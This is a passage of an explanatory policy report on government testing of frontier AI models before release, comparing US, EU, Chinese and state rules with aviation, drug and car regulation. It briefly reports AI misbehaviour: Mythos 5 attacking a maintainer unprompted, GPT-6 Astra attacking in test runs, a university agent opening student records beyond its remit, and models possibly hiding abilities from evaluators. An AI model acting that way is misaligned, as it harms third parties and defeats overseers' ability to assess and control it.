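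Officials presented the document to companies the next day and did not let them scan or photograph it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the document.

Public knowledge of the document comes mainly from people who described it to Axios. The document covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

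Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The results would then apply to something close to the product customers get, but the developer would have less time to fix any problems.

The framework excludes open models and says it should not be read as restricting them after release. But an early review would be more useful for open models, because a developer can add a filter to a closed model after a bad result, while nobody can recall copies of an open one.

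*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. After the Hugging Face break-in, Axios found that the framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and list the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

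The accord contains four voluntary steps, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

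In a state evaluation, AISI or CAISI tries to make a model do something dangerous, while auditors of this kind would check whether a company's controls work. A good audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own test results, which a state evaluator with access only to the model would miss. But none of the terms that Rugaber and colleagues describe require the companies to publish the audit reports, and some companies were already doing part of what they promised.

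### What a developer loses by declining

A developer that refuses a federal review breaks no law and pays no fine, but it gives up some influence over which partners get its model early, and perhaps some goodwill. It also avoids up to 30 days of waiting and what the Congressional Research Service calls "more probing questions" about its model's design and training data.

The government's goodwill may matter more than the order suggests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials might use the early reviews to impose "soft mandates" or obtain concessions. The government buys AI systems, negotiates over data centres and controls exports, so it has many ways to disadvantage a developer that displeases it.

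The government used one of them on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the department's order unprecedented. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned off both models for every customer. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and a company that sells over the internet seldom knows its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check it.

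The government did not publish the directive (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Anthropic said it believed there had been a misunderstanding.

The directive had a much greater effect than any finding AISI or CAISI had published. Anthropic had been cooperating with CAISI, so cooperation does not protect a developer from a sudden order, though it may help to repair relations. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Axios in September that "we trust Anthropic", because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a "supply chain risk", a label it had received after refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A developer deciding whether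 to cooperate therefore has to guess which part of the government it needs to satisfy.

### Where the law requires a test

The European Union, China and two American states place legal duties on developers, but only China requires developers to obtain official acceptance before offering a model to the public.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most large developers have also signed a code of practice under which they have outside experts test the model in most cases and send the AI Office a report on it around the time of release, though they can release the model without waiting for a reply.

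The EU's AI Office can test a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, but the Act does not require it to do so before release. If the office finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

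China's rules, in force since 15 August 2023, cover AI services that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. The developer has to assess the service's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Its officials also question the model themselves. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after regulators cleared it.

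A technical document from February 2024 set out the developer's part of the assessment. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000. The model must answer at least 90% of these acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. The document's 31 listed risks mainly concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and people's rights, so a chatbot could pass without being tested on whether it can hack into a bank. The rules also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

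California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, summarise their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies.

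New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Place | State test before release | Developer's own duties | Main penalty |
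|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary | None specific to frontier models | None for declining |
| European Union | Possible but not required | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million, withdrawal |
| China | Official acceptance required for public services | Security assessment and filing | Suspension of the service |
| California | None | Published plan, risk summaries, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
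| New York (from 2027) | None | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The two state laws depend heavily on what developers disclose about themselves. Axios reported that state laws did not capture what had happened at Hugging Face. The two laws may also not last. Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* reported in 2025 that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had vowed to revive a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws.

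### Bills for compulsory federal testing

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is the most direct proposal for federal testing. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. Those that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

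The bill makes taking part a condition of release, but it sets no score that a model must reach. A developer that cooperated fully and got a terrible result could apparently still release the model, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, describes the arrangement as "testing and approval". The department would have about a year to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and that system might include a pass mark.

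The bill has not advanced since its introduction on 29 September 2025, when the Senate referred it to Cruz's committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. It will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. One, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluations before deployment but is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The other, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, outlines security testing for frontier models. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader John Thune were preparing a safety bill. Gold's sources considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

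### The case for a compulsory gate

Hawley and Blumenthal argue that the risks of AI are growing "unchecked and underreported" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). When testing is voluntary, developers that expect a bad result have the most reason to decline, and those are the cases where a test would be most useful. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, made a similar point about a model considered too dangerous for the public, saying he was not sure that every AI company would have been as responsible about the timing of its release (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*).

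A compulsory test would also apply to competitors. Without one, a company that spends a month fixing a flaw may lose customers to a rival that releases a similar model in the meantime. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that reducing the harm requires liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" among developers, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions.

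GPT-6 Astra illustrates another argument for a gate. When a state evaluator and a developer get opposite results, someone has to decide which test better represents real use. At present the developer decides, and it loses money if it sides with the evaluator. A regulator with the power to delay a release could require a third test.

### The case against

Trump said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Industry representatives had argued that the 90-day review in the May draft would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). If open models lag behind closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, a 90-day wait would use up 43% to 75% of a closed model's lead, and a 30-day wait 14% to 25%. The developer would lose less if it kept working on its next model during the review,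 or if it needed the time for its own testing anyway.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later he told Cruz's committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

A more technical objection is that results can differ from one test to another. A rule that allowed attacks in no more than 5% of runs would have blocked GPT-6 Astra on AISI's test, where it attacked in 32%, but cleared it on OpenAI's. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, who wrote the 2024 papers on proxy tasks and on the limits of AI evaluations, share the doubts about measurement but still favour regulation. They want regulators to make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

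The power to stop a release could also serve political ends. Mingyan Liu objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that under the June order the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes that independent, government-funded research centres that take no money from developers assess the models, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

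After the June directive, Anthropic objected to the standard the government had applied. The company said that applying it across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

That episode is good evidence that a government can use such power abruptly, but weaker evidence against a gate set up by law, because the United States had no gate at the time. A statute could require published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal. An administration could still abuse the process, for example by appointing examiners who favoured one company, but any company they ruled against would have a written decision to challenge in court.

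## Arguments over whether the comparison holds

People who want governments to test AI models usually point to an industry where the state already runs tests, often aviation or medicine and sometimes self-driving cars. Few claim a close match, so most of the argument is about which parts of the older systems would work for AI.

### Nine industries and three steps

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked whether the state or private firms should test advanced AI. They studied nine auditing systems, eight of them American, including those for airliners, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They did not study cars, small drones or robots.

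They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how costly it is to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Government agencies did more of the auditing themselves where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. From this pattern the researchers derived three steps:

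1. Decide how critical the audit is. A critical one needs an independent auditor, either a public body or a firm that the public body appoints.
2. Find out who has, or could build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Private firms may be more efficient if there are many products to check and little sensitive information.
3. Choose the auditor who fits both answers.

For AI, they concluded that public bodies should themselves carry out the evaluations that need deep access to a model and concern national security. Private firms could audit a company's management and security and run standard benchmarks under state oversight.

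This conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous AI is, so two officials who disagree about the risks could follow the same three steps and choose different auditors. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66 on average and aviation 2.43, while accounting and radio devices scored 1.43. For advanced AI, the researchers gave a range of 1.7 to 2.86. The lowest score would make AI less critical than the cybersecurity of power grids, and the highest would make it more critical than every industry in the study.

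The study also doesn't measure whether the auditing works, only who does it, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Governments are heavily involved in aviation, yet by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

Stein and colleagues estimated that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff to audit AI. They scaled the number of staff at other agencies to the size of the AI industry. Starting from the 1,800 people who audit aviation, this gave 600 to 900, but starting from 40 nuclear cybersecurity staff, it gave 1,250 to 2,000, so the estimate is very rough.

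### Cummings on self-driving cars

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, joined NHTSA as its senior safety adviser in late 2021. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argued that language models and self-driving cars both make statistical guesses from past data, so the cars' failures are a warning about other kinds of AI. She wanted regulators to set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits.

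Cummings (2026) draws her main evidence in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* from California's 2023 self-driving car crashes, which she sorted by apparent cause. In half, another vehicle hit the car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for something that wasn't there. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people. The remaining 17% involved missed objects or bad planning, and by her account these were the only failures developers had anticipated. She concluded that simulation alone will miss hidden faults and that governments should pay for physical test ranges. Her paper is about weapons, but the argument applies to any test in an artificial setting.

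Cummings compares the 50% with about 30% for human drivers, but these percentages do not show that the cars are dangerous, because a share can rise while the number of crashes falls. If human drivers had 100 crashes, 30 of them from behind, and robotaxis had 40 over the same distance, 20 of them from behind, the robotaxis would have a higher share of rear-end crashes but fewer crashes of that kind and fewer of other kinds. Waymo's large reduction in junction crashes would raise its rear-end share in this way.

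Cummings also rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because remote staff help the cars. Waymo's crash comparisons cover the whole service, including that help, and the service does crash less often than human drivers. Her statement that generative AI cannot reliably do mathematics is also outdated. Six months later, Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, described an OpenAI system that had produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check.

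Her argument for realistic tests holds despite these objections. AISI discovered how Mythos 5 treated strangers only because its test had a live internet connection, and the test put those strangers at risk.

### No fixed operating domain

The operator of a shuttle in Singapore can list every road on its route, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. A regulator could test each use instead of the whole model. If a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes, testers can measure how often it omits an allergy. This approach is close to the boundaries and permits that Cummings proposed, but it does not cover the general chatbot that millions of people use for anything they like.

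A stated boundary also needs enforcing. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes a university's AI agent that was meant to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. The university hired August to audit the system, and August found that the agent had begun opening students' personal records. The agent did nothing further with the records, and the engineers fixed the fault without officially recording it.

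Self-driving cars have a milder form of this problem. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said that its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had discarded a correct laser reading. Cummings warned that a fleet could make similar mistakes after moving to a city with different buses. Testers can add those buses to their scenarios, because a city has a limited number of bus types.

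AI evaluators reduce the problem by starting with a harm instead of a list of uses. This works better for testing dangerous abilities than for finding occasional misbehavior during ordinary work, which may depend on the setting.

### Changes faster than the tests

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer may adjust the model or the software around it, and users may change their behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By 7 October it had tested GPT-6.1 Astra and found weaknesses in how the model handled permissions, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (凤凰网, 2026). Those dates are 34 days apart, and the federal government may take 30 days to review a single model.

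One answer, from Brundage and colleagues, is that auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds and treat it as expired when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's management. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automatic checks would run continuously in between.

Carmakers already change vehicles after selling them. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its robotaxis' software because the cars kept driving around stopped school buses. Software recalls like this don't require taking the cars to a garage. Under UN rules that the EU has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024, a carmaker must have an audited system for managing software updates and must go back to the approval authority if an update affects something the authority approved.

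Since 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it, and the maker can then make the listed changes without a new application. An AI developer could write a plan like this for its filters but not for a newly trained model, because it does not know in advance what the model will be able to do.

AI evaluators also have an advantage over vehicle testers. A crash test destroys a car, and a track can hold only a few vehicles at once, but an evaluator with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of a model overnight. This makes it fairly easy to repeat an old test after each update, though designing new tests for new abilities and reading the results take longer.

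### Weights that nobody can recall

A closed model is easier to withdraw than a car. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 and restored it 18 days later (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A carmaker, by contrast, has to persuade owners to bring in their vehicles, or at least to install an update.

Developers cannot recall published weights. DeepSeek, for example, could not retrieve the copies of V4 Pro that others have downloaded. American car regulation is therefore a poor model for open weights, because it relies on finding defects after sale and ordering recalls. European type approval is a better one, because the authority approves a vehicle type before the first sale. The fact that a release is irreversible is a reason to test earlier and does not show that testing is useless.

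A government can delay only the developers it has power over. An American requirement to pass tests before release would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. Testing closed models can still give hospitals and banks some warning and time to prepare. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, a dangerous ability in a new closed model may be freely available within a year.

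Drones are a partial precedent for AI models. Hobbyists can build a drone and fly it with free autopilot software such as ArduPilot, and the FAA cannot recall the code. It regulates the flight instead, by restricting where people may fly and fining those who break the rules. However, a drone over an airport is easy to notice, while inspectors can see very little when someone runs a model on a private computer.

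### Users who intend harm

A crash test measures how well a car protects people in an accident, not whether its owner will drive into a crowd, and regulators don't refuse to approve cars because somebody might. An AI model, however, may cause harm by doing exactly what its user wants, such as helping to attack a hospital's network.

Testers can deal with this by playing the attacker. Brundage and colleagues include deliberate misuse among the four kinds of risk an auditor should cover, and they use penetration testing as one of their precedents. In a penetration test, a company hires experts to break into its systems under agreed rules. The experts report the weaknesses they find in order of severity, and may return to attack the repaired system.

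Carmakers faced a milder version of the problem of deliberate attacks in 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep over a mobile network. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, although the Jeep's brakes and steering had no mechanical fault. The safety recall system could therefore handle harm that an attacker intended.

An attack on the Jeep would have harmed its driver, so the owner and the company wanted the same repair. When the user of an AI model is the attacker, a stricter safeguard also obstructs honest users, because a security engineer and a burglar may ask the same question. An evaluator can measure how many harmful requests the model answers and how many legitimate ones it refuses. Choosing an acceptable balance between them is a political decision that no crash laboratory has had to make in quite this form.

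AI models can also cause harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer without being asked to. Such behaviour is closer to the malfunctions that vehicle testers look for than to deliberate misuse.

### Expertise inside the companies

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described people who can test frontier models properly as the scarcest resource and said they increasingly work in the private sector. Money explains much of this. If an evaluator needed 300 specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, employing them would cost $75 million a year, or seven and a half times the American centre's budget.

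The FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff shows the danger of an overseer depending on a company's experts. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of those employees perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an overseer without its own expertise risks approving a company's work without real scrutiny.

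A tester does not always need to know as much as the maker, though. A few university engineers with portable instruments exposed emissions cheating by Volkswagen, which employed thousands of engineers. Cummings told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that her team had driven cars towards an inflatable pedestrian at 40 mph a couple of hundred times. The tests showed that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. AISI has also found flaws in the safeguards of companies with far more money than it has.

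Outside evaluators are more likely to lack the knowledge they need when they try to determine why a model failed or whether it is hiding an ability. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu recommended research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have technical staff and secure facilities. These centres would still have to compete with AI developers for specialists.

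### Drugs, aircraft, reactors or auditors

Proposals for AI differ in the industry they copy, and each industry's system depends on being able to measure something and on somebody being able to say no:

| Precedent | What testers have to measure | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Drug licensing | Benefits and harms in a sample of patients | The regulator, before sale |
| Aircraft certification | Whether a design meets detailed standards | The regulator, before the aircraft enters service |
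| Nuclear and pathogen controls | How much damage the material could do | The regulator, before and during the work |
| Private auditing | Whether a company does what it claims or what a standard requires | Customers, insurers or a government that requires an audit |

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, prefers the first of these. Hinton pointed out that a company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which he said costs about a billion dollars, and argued that AI should face at least the same requirement. Under this system, the developer has to prove that its product is safe, so a lack of evidence counts against the developer.

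Drug trials and AI evaluations have similar limits. Even a trial with thousands of patients can miss a rare side effect, and doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA never considered. The agency therefore collects reports after approval and can take a drug off the market, but a regulator could not withdraw an AI model whose weights had been published. Clinical researchers also agree in advance on what to measure, such as survival after five years. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which draws on both clinical trials and aviation, concedes that people disagree much more about what an AI evaluation should measure.

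Aircraft engineers aim to keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. They calculate the rate from the failure rates of separate parts, as in a drone's safety case. An AI model has no equivalent parts with known failure rates. Aviation's system for reporting accidents and near misses would be easier to copy. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports two of its principles, keeping reporting separate from liability and having independent authorities investigate, and neither requires an agreed pass mark.

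*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) bases its proposal on the regulation of nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, and federal examiners would work inside the leading companies. This approach copes well with frequent updates because the examiners could follow a model as it changed. But a dangerous ability is harder to measure than uranium, which an inspector can weigh. An evaluator who finds no such ability may have tested badly, or the model may have hidden it, and the model would then get a low hazard level and weak safeguards.

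Private auditing requires less scientific knowledge, because an auditor can establish that a company skipped a test it had promised to run even if nobody knows what score would be safe. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and admit that the top two, including the one that could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. They also want a publicly approved body to supervise the auditors. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

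The main difficulty is who pays the auditor. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the one that American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of offering them in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations article responds by noting that before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose products they rated. The article recommends that no industry money go towards writing the standards, though companies could pay for shared testing tools.

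Rasser would rather have a government agency with its own statute. He argues that the lack of one already lets companies influence decisions. Before the June order against Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the treasury secretary. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the finding.

American policy now draws on more than one of these precedents. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that a new Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence before release.

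A licensing authority would have to decide what counts as safe enough. Cummings, who has done paid work for California, said in the Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings* that she didn't think anyone knew what "safe enough" meant for self-driving cars. California has still granted permits to some companies and suspended Cruise's. A regulator can refuse permits before the science is settled, but companies then depend more on its judgement and know less about what they must do to pass.
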